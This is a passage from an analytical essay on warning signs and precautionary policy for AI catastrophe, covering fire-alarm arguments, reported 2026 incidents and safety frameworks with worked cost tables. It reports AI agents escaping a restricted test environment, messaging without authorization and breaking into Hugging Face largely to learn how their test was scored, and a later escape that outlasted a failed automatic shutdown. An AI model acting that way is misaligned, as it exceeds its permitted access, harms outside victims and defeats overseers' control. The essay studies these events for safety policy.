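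Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. AI progress provides evidence, as smoke does, but no signal that makes it socially acceptable to act. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned partly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. People can explain away later achievements in the same way.

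He also doubted that experts would recognize the moment. At one conference, just after most of a panel of prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was far away, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the institute where Yudkowsky works, quotes his conclusion about this lack of an alarm: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

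One reader disputed the claim that no alarm for AI is possible, arguing that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to do so from childhood. If so, governments and companies could agree on a warning signal, even an imperfect one, and practice responding to it. This is a good objection, though somebody would have to organize the drills before most people believed the danger was real.

Other people hope that warning shots, limited incidents that show a larger danger is real, will prompt action. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms. An AI system trying to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been a fire alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but there was no such agreement,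 and the result did not prompt a general response. The advantage of a warning shot is that people can see actual harm, but it works only if the danger first appears in a form small enough to survive and people then draw the right lesson.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had directed them to do it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

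There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's account, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give this sequence:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging unauthorized messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert about related activity. On-call staff decided that the test could continue.
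- **July 5:** OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and resumed testing. The leaders of the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.
- **July 11 to 13:** The attack on Hugging Face reached its peak.
- **July 16 and 17:** Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI, still unaware of its own role, asked as a customer whether its data was affected.
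- **July 19 to 21:** Another alert led OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly.

Outsiders had warned of something similar. In the spring, METR had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. The report described the kind of event but not its date or victim. The break-in was therefore at most a grey swan for people who had read METR's work. For OpenAI's leaders, much of it was an unknown known, because people in their own company had seen the early signs.

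Betts's account fits the June decision best, since staff received the alert, considered it and let the test continue. Wohlstetter's account fits July 5, when the company had relevant information that had not reached the people who needed it. Clarke and Eddy's account fits less well because, although METR was a credible outside source of warnings, the published accounts don't show that OpenAI's leaders considered its finding and rejected it.

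Better detection alone would have gained little time. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its staff had seen related behavior in May, about six weeks before the breach. That was reason to find out what the agents were doing before giving them more hacking tests, even though it didn't predict this particular attack.

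The independent investigation reveals more about the agents' behavior than about OpenAI's. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorization and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they noted. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, so the public depends on the company to explain why people did not act sooner. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI's blog post says early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, while its technical report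 says only that they "could" have.

### What the warnings changed

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that it had extended its monitoring, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored.

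It is less clear that the warning shot caused the pause. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". An unreleased model called Astra had also shown signs of reaching a level of hacking ability at which OpenAI's policy required a pause. Both the warning shot and the policy gave OpenAI a reason to pause, and outsiders can't tell whether either would have been enough on its own.

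*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10%. It also reports that days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down. Amodei warned that without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. His warning is easier to check than most because it has a date. But it is also conditional, so if nothing happens by September 2027, people won't know whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never that close.

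On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that this could not happen and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring did flag the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) notes that the improvements OpenAI had made after July had proved insufficient. IANS reports that the company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out further test attacks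 of its own on the system.

The leading companies signed a letter about "pacing" AI development, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, although Veiga reports that three of its models had hacked into other organizations during tests. President Trump accepted the need for some regulation but played down the need for his administration to check AI development. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that members of Congress promoted an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

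State governments began to investigate. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents, according to Axios.

These events count partly against Yudkowsky. He expected people to stay silent for fear of looking foolish, but by September the head of a leading AI company was publicly discussing an AI takeover of the internet. His prediction that the evidence would remain open to dispute was more accurate. Some observers stressed that people had switched off safeguards in the July tests, which made the break-in look like a testing mistake. His theory is also hard to refute, because any remaining disagreement seems to confirm it. People who hoped for warning shots were right that an incident could prompt costly action. But the action came mostly from the company responsible, and it did not prevent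 a second escape about two months after the first.

### The parts of a working warning system

A warning system needs indicators named in advance, so that people can't easily explain away a result after seeing it. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes asking experts to map which advances would lead to which others, then choosing early signs, or "canaries", from the map. The technical precursors discussed earlier, such as slower recovery from AI-related failures, could also serve as indicators.

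Someone must also be responsible for deciding how to respond to a warning. After the July incident, OpenAI set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or allow it to restart. Written policies had not been enough before the incident. OpenAI (2026) had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, at about the time its staff first saw agents reaching the internet.

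When a response is agreed in advance, the decision-maker doesn't have to argue for it during a crisis. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop.

Incident reporting lets one organization learn from another's near misses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The EU's AI Act leaves a gap because it requires reports of serious incidents only for models on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was never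 released, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains.

The table applies these parts, along with rehearsal, to the scenario of an AI-assisted pandemic.

| Part | Example | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named indicators | Every new leading model goes through a laboratory trial with novices. | The trial measures a skill that attackers don't need. | Dangerous incidents occur while every indicator looks normal. |
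| Someone who must decide | One named official can order a company to restrict a model. | Each team assumes that another is responsible. | Alerts stay open for days, and the records contain discussion but no decision. |
| An agreed response | The company blocks risky biology requests within a day and alerts firms that make DNA. | The response is so expensive that nobody dares to use it. | Managers grant repeated exceptions or raise the threshold once a model reaches it. |
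| Incident reporting | Companies share attempted misuse and near misses with a public health agency. | Staff fear blame, or the rules leave out unreleased models. | Reports fall while AI use grows, or victims discover incidents first. |
| Rehearsal | Developers, DNA firms and hospitals respond to a simulated attack. | Organizers announce the exercise and make it easy. | Teams respond quickly in exercises and slowly in real incidents. |

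Rehearsal is the easiest part to neglect, because an untested system looks the same as one that works. OpenAI's failed shutdown in September is the sort of fault a realistic drill might have found. Real emergencies are too rare to show how reliably a team responds. Drills provide more evidence, but it accumulates slowly. If a team stopped the simulated danger in all 12 of its monthly drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. Even that figure assumes the team would respond to a real alarm as it does to a drill, and staff who recognize a drill may behave better than usual, as an AI model may when it recognizes a test.

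## Choosing precautions when the kind of risk is uncertain

Organizations that agree on responses in advance must choose them before anyone knows whether a catastrophe would be unforeseeable, self-reinforcing or the result of a measured trend. People who stress unforeseeable dangers argue for broad precaution or general resilience. Those who stress feedback loops want limits on AI systems that improve AI, and those who trust the trends prefer safeguards that take effect when AI reaches set levels of capability. A policy that suits one kind of risk may do little against another, and some policies cost far more than others.

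### Precaution against ruin

An unknowable risk has no agreed probability, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't work for it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a rule for such cases in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. If an action might severely harm the whole public, nobody should take it until its supporters show with near-certainty that it is safe. The rule is decisive only for ruin, meaning a loss from which a system can't recover, such as extinction. For local harm that people can repair, Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

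Their argument rests on repetition. If an activity carries the same chance of ruin, p, every year, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)^n

If the risk of ruin is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, even though the risk in any single year looks acceptable. Taleb and colleagues therefore want policymakers to treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

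The calculation holds only if the risk persists. If safety work halved a 1% risk every year, the chance of ruin over all future years would be about 2%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that AI is a roll of dice with fixed odds, because developers and governments can change the odds. The odds can also worsen as models become more capable, so the calculation is still a good argument against accepting a steady yearly risk for the sake of progress.

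Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can justify even a tiny chance of it. But halting AI could also carry a small chance of ruin, for example by depriving people of a tool against a natural pandemic. Both options would then have infinite expected harm, so the argument would rule out both. A defender can sensibly reply that people should choose whichever option has the lower chance of ruin, but that requires the probabilities that the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

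Taleb and colleagues apply the rule when harm could spread through a connected system and become irreversible. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops on these grounds but consider the harm from nuclear power more limited and better understood. By the same test, a lasting loss of human control over AI would be ruin. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a million people would spread worldwide, but humanity would recover, so the rule would not determine which precautions to take against it.

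Developers may also find the standard impossible to meet. Taleb and colleagues don't accept a clean record as evidence against ruin, which is reasonable because, as in the turkey example, a long safe record can precede a disaster. But they don't make clear what evidence a developer could offer instead.

### Kolt's five principles

The legal scholar Kolt (2023), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, also thinks that AI's worst harms are hard to foresee, but rejects the precautionary principle. Restrictions have downsides too, including the loss of a technology's benefits, and they can backfire, as some COVID-19 lockdowns did by reducing access to health care. Kolt looks instead to maximin, a rule that picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Cass Sunstein, whose work Kolt draws on, considers maximin a poor guide to most public policy but a useful one when nobody can assign probabilities.

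Kolt offers regulators five principles:

- Anticipate large-scale harm and try to reduce it.
- Combine different strategies that are unlikely to fail together.
- Choose rules that keep working as AI systems multiply.
- Keep testing new rules and dropping bad ones.
- Give worst cases extra weight in cost-benefit analysis.

A government could combine strategies by making chip manufacturers vet their customers, making developers restrict risky uses, and letting several auditing firms compete to inspect AI systems. It could test a rule by paying people who find flaws in AI systems, then planting some flaws to see whether anyone reports them.

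The principles can conflict. Kolt argues that human oversight of every important AI decision would be too expensive at scale and that regulators will need automated auditors. But an auditor built on the same AI model as the system it inspects could share its blind spots and fail when it does. The first principle also fits grey swans better than black ones, because regulators can't anticipate a danger that lies outside all their models. The case for varied strategies is stronger for black swans, since it doesn't depend on knowing which danger will arrive.

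### Antifragile design

The paper *Position*, which calls black swans inevitable in complex AI systems, argues that AI safety should be antifragile, Taleb's term for things that get stronger under stress. Robust systems, by contrast, withstand shocks, and resilient ones recover from them.

The paper measures antifragility by comparing the real-world results of the plan that an AI system or its developers chose with those of the best possible plan. The system is antifragile if the average gap between the two falls as experience accumulates, and fragile if it rises. For example, a system with yearly gaps of 10, 8, 6 and 4 would be antifragile, because its running averages would be 10, 9, 8 and 7.

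Developers would get this improvement by adding new attacks to their tests, inviting outsiders to try to break their systems, and sharing discoveries in a public register like the one for software flaws. The paper treats reliance on a single passed test as a sign of fragility.

One objection is that people can learn only from failures they survive, and a running average could fall for years before one fatal failure. In response, *Position* recommends that developers cause small, recoverable failures in simulations and isolated test environments. This is good advice, but isolation can fail, as it did before the Hugging Face break-in. The paper accepts that nobody can avoid every rare failure and aims only to shrink the gap.

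### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical probabilities of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for resilience, which means acting beforehand to limit the damage from a shock, whatever its source. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which keeps powerful AI in a few hands through licenses, export controls or bans on openly released models. Nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligent AI, but it would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. Open models would strengthen ordinary defenders but make a superintelligence harder to control.

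Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), supports this with the history of computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, the main response was better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than limits on who could go online. US restrictions on encryption software failed, and officials and courts eventually reversed them. Encryption became the basis of online banking. Nuclear controls are easier to enforce because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rivals can match a leading model within months.

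Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These steps would help whether or not the attackers used AI.

Society survived every mistake it made with computer worms and encryption, so they are weak precedents for a risk of ruin. A delay of a few months can also be valuable if defenders use it well, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They also acknowledge that the US government has neglected resilience, the policy they favor, because it requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to fund them. Someone who doubts that governments can enforce restrictions has similar reasons to doubt that they will build resilience.

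Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Taleb and colleagues that nobody can reliably calculate the risk, but they reach nearly the opposite policy. Taleb and colleagues put the burden of proof on people who want to proceed, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others' freedom. The disagreement depends largely on whether the harm would be reversible, because resilience works only if people survive to repair the damage.

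Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, whose estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 was about 2% until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers had seven years to make those measurements and knew exactly what to measure. Calling an AI catastrophe a black swan therefore isn't enough to choose a policy, because the choice also depends on whether people could recover and whether they have time to learn more.

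### Limits on self-improvement

If the danger comes from feedback, a government could ban AI systems from doing some kinds of AI research, limit how quickly one generation of systems follows another, or require developers to monitor automated research closely.

Ord's analysis of generation times shows how a speed limit could work. If capability doubles with every generation, a mandatory gap of six months between generations would limit growth to fourfold a year. But developers could respond by making each generation a bigger improvement, so the rule would also have to limit the size of the improvement or the computing power used to achieve it.

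Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, shows how hard it is to define the point at which such rules should apply. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without major AI contributions, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend points to further acceleration.

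METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is close to the second condition, but uncertain enough that a developer could argue either way about whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it specified that progress has to accelerate overall, so AI that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count.

The policy also describes a monitoring plan in which Anthropic would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models. This would help detect harmful goals passing from one model to the next, provided the AI doing the searching doesn't share those goals.

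A common objection to banning automated research is that it could also improve safety. Exempting safety work might answer this, but much of that work uses the same skills and code as capability work, so a company could relabel its capability projects as safety research. Rivals who ignored a ban would also gain an advantage. A ban would not address feedback outside laboratories. Sornette, Lera and Wu's compulsory delays on AI decisions are better suited to that problem.

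### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if an AI model reaches a stated capability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents it as a way to prepare for fast, unpredictable advances without slowing AI unnecessarily. Karnofsky (2024) calls the capabilities that should trigger action "tripwires" and says a developer should delay a model if the safeguards aren't ready.

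For the AI-assisted pandemic, the tripwire could be a model's ability to give people with basic scientific training significant help in making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. Once a model had this ability, the developer would have to block such help reliably and protect the model from theft.

This approach assumes that people can detect the capability before it does harm and still have time to act. The right warning level depends on how fast the capability is growing. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build and the capability doubles every seven months. Work must then begin when the capability is at about 41% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 3.6 months, work must begin at about 18%. A company that keeps the 41% warning level when progress speeds up this much will finish its safeguard too late.

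Anthropic has the longest record with these commitments. In its first policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

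Anthropic (2026) reports mixed results from its old policy. The commitments pushed the company to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Some of the strictest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to provide alone.

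The revised policy makes some of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation where a race is most dangerous. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case.

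Many outside observers think the change broke Anthropic's commitments, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some now consider voluntary promises from AI companies worthless. But on November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to the release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), the company put off the main stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January.

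Anthropic therefore delayed training without its old pledge, which shows that a company can act without a formal trigger. A six-week delay is weak evidence that it would accept a much longer one while competitors continued. CyberScoop reports that Amodei may extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. It also reports that he has called for federal training pauses, which would bind competitors too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy that covers the speed of research as well as dangerous releases.

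*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises another objection. People writing conditions for a pause in 2020 might have included AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, and development continued. Deception by a weak model may be less dangerous than people imagined in 2020, but a company could give the same kind of reason for ignoring any threshold its models had just crossed.

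Governments could make the commitments harder to abandon. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that powerful countries promise to act when AI reaches agreed danger levels and then check one another's compliance. A reader objected that this would let countries race until they were close to danger and hope they could stop there. Setting the agreed levels well below the point of danger would reduce this problem but cause more unnecessary pauses.

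### What current rules assume

Laws and company policies seldom specify whether they treat AI catastrophe as a black swan, a dragon king or a foreseeable trend, but their design implies one of these views. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) describes two proposals in Congress. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Rep. Greg Casar, who introduced it with Sen. Bernie Sanders, has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

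OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a system of safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The EU's AI Act places special duties on AI uses it lists as high-risk, but the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

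| Rule | Reading it fits best | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unknowable risk, because it would stop development without waiting to learn the route to harm | Work in other countries, or harm from models that already exist |
| Casar's narrower ban | Feedback | A disaster caused by AI that people improved in the ordinary way |
| Anthropic's revised policy | Trends, with one threshold for feedback | An ambiguous test result, or a race with a careless competitor |
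| OpenAI's safety cases | Trends and other known dangers | A failure that the written argument assumes can't happen |
| White House accord | None in particular, since auditors can look for any kind of problem | Dangers outside the auditors' standards, or companies that don't take part |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Known dangers that regulators can list | A harmful use missing from the list, or harm before the duties begin |

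A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the precautionary principle does, but it requires much less than near-certainty. OpenAI's agent escape in September showed that a safety case is only as reliable as its assumptions. Kolt criticized an early version of the EU's AI Act for making its list of high-risk uses slow to update, and such delays matter more if dangerous uses are hard to predict.

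### A decision with invented numbers

A planner who can't tell which reading is right can weight each one and compare the total cost of each policy. In this example, the three readings have equal weight, and policy costs and losses are in the same units. The expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its damage.

| Policy | Cost | Loss prevented: trend | Loss prevented: feedback | Loss prevented: unknowable | Total cost if the expected loss is 20 | Total cost if the expected loss is 10 |
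|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20 | 10 |
| Capability thresholds | 1 | 80% | 30% | 10% | 13 | 7 |
| Limit on feedback | 3 | 40% | 80% | 20% | 13.7 | 8.3 |
| Halt | 10 | 95% | 95% | 90% | 11.3 | 10.7 |

Thresholds, for example, prevent 40% of the loss on average. If the expected loss is 20, they reduce it to 12, and adding their cost of 1 gives a total of 13.

The halt gives the lowest total loss of any policy when the expected loss if nothing is done is 20, but it is worse than doing nothing when that expected loss is 10. The halt itself adds a loss of 10 in both cases, while the expected loss it prevents falls from 18.7 to 9.3. It is better than thresholds only when the expected loss if nothing is done is above about 16.9, and better than doing nothing only when it is above about 10.7.

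Two people could therefore agree on every percentage in the table and still choose different policies because one thinks catastrophe is twice as likely as the other does. People often disagree about AI by more than a factor of two, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed.

The weights matter too. The next table gives one reading a weight of 60% and the other two 20% each.

| Reading with most weight | Cheapest policy if the expected loss is 20 | Cheapest policy if the expected loss is 10 |
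|---|---|---|
| Trend | Thresholds (9.8) | Thresholds (5.4) |
| Feedback | Limit on feedback (11) | Limit on feedback (7) |
| Unknowable | Halt (11.6) | Thresholds (8.2) |

If the expected loss is 20, the policy depends on which reading the planner favors. If it is 10, even a planner who leans toward unknowable risk should choose thresholds, because the halt costs too much relative to the loss at stake.

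The planner could also combine policies. If thresholds and a limit on feedback worked independently, together they would cost 4 and prevent about 67% of the loss with equal weights. The total would be 10.5 for an expected loss of 20, which is better than the halt, and 7.3 for an expected loss of 10, nearly as good as thresholds alone. The gain would be smaller if both policies depended on the same tests, since a model that deceived those tests could undermine both.

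The percentages for the halt apply only if everyone stops. If some developers carried on and the halt prevented only 30% of the loss under every reading, the total would be 24, compared with an expected loss of 20 from doing nothing. This is the best argument against one company or country halting alone. Advocates can reply that somebody has to show a halt is possible before others will join, but the benefit of setting that example is hard to estimate.

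Taleb and colleagues would object to the whole calculation if the loss were ruin. If ruin counted as an infinite loss, every total in the table would be infinite, because even the halt leaves some risk. A planner who then chose the option with the lowest chance of ruin would pick the halt, no matter what it sacrificed. The table is more useful for large losses that people could recover from, or for planners who don't treat any loss as infinite.

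### Measures that help under every reading

Some measures can be justified without settling how much weight each reading deserves. If a measure cost 0.5 and prevented 10% of the loss under all three readings, it would be worthwhile for any expected loss above 5, whichever reading was right. *AI as Normal Technology* uses the term "no regret" for policies that help however AI develops, and its examples include early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

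Four measures look especially sound for the dangers discussed here:

- **Incident reports that cover unreleased models.** They add data to the trends, can reveal automated research going wrong, and give other companies a chance to notice a danger nobody expected.
- **Outside access to records of AI research.** Auditors could check capability claims and measure feedback, and investigators could trace the cause of a surprise.
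- **A rehearsed way to stop AI systems.** Thresholds and limits on feedback both depend on it, and it is useful even when staff don't yet understand what has gone wrong.
- **Better defenses outside AI companies.** DNA screening, spare hospital capacity and faster software repairs would reduce harm from many causes.

Attackers can learn from incident reports, so companies may need to share some details privately. Hospitals and software repairs would do little against AI agents that far outmatched human defenders, and such agents might tamper with records or resist a shutdown. These measures are therefore a minimum. Planners who give significant weight to those dangers would still have to decide whether to impose limits or halts.

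### Which preparations can wait

Governments can't do everything at once, so they also have to decide what to do first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, considers which problems people could leave to future AI. It forecasts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Much work would then be easier to do later. For example, AI could soon find new drugs faster than people searching by hand.

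According to Forethought, people should prepare now in three situations:

- The danger would arrive before AI able to deal with it.
- The chance to act will close early, because a treaty takes years to negotiate or a first decision sets a lasting precedent.
- Early work would make helpful AI available sooner or to more of the people who need it.

The opportunity to agree to share power, for example, may not last. Before a race is decided, two countries might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has little reason to share. Forethought thinks work on nanotechnology can mostly wait, though it would still like a few people to develop expertise.

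The test relies partly on the feedback reading, because it assumes that much more capable AI will arrive soon and that people will be able to trust it. Someone who doubts either assumption has less reason to postpone anything. But the point about delays applies under every reading, because a hospital takes years to build whether AI progress is smooth or explosive.

DNA screening, hospital capacity and agreements on who can restrict a model should come first in preparing for an AI-assisted pandemic. They take a long time to arrange, and an attack could happen before AI is good enough to stop it. Detailed rules for a particular model's biological skills can wait until testers know what those skills are, provided the tests are ready. Drug companies could leave some of the search for treatments to more capable future AI, but governments would still need factories and trained staff to produce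 and deliver those treatments.
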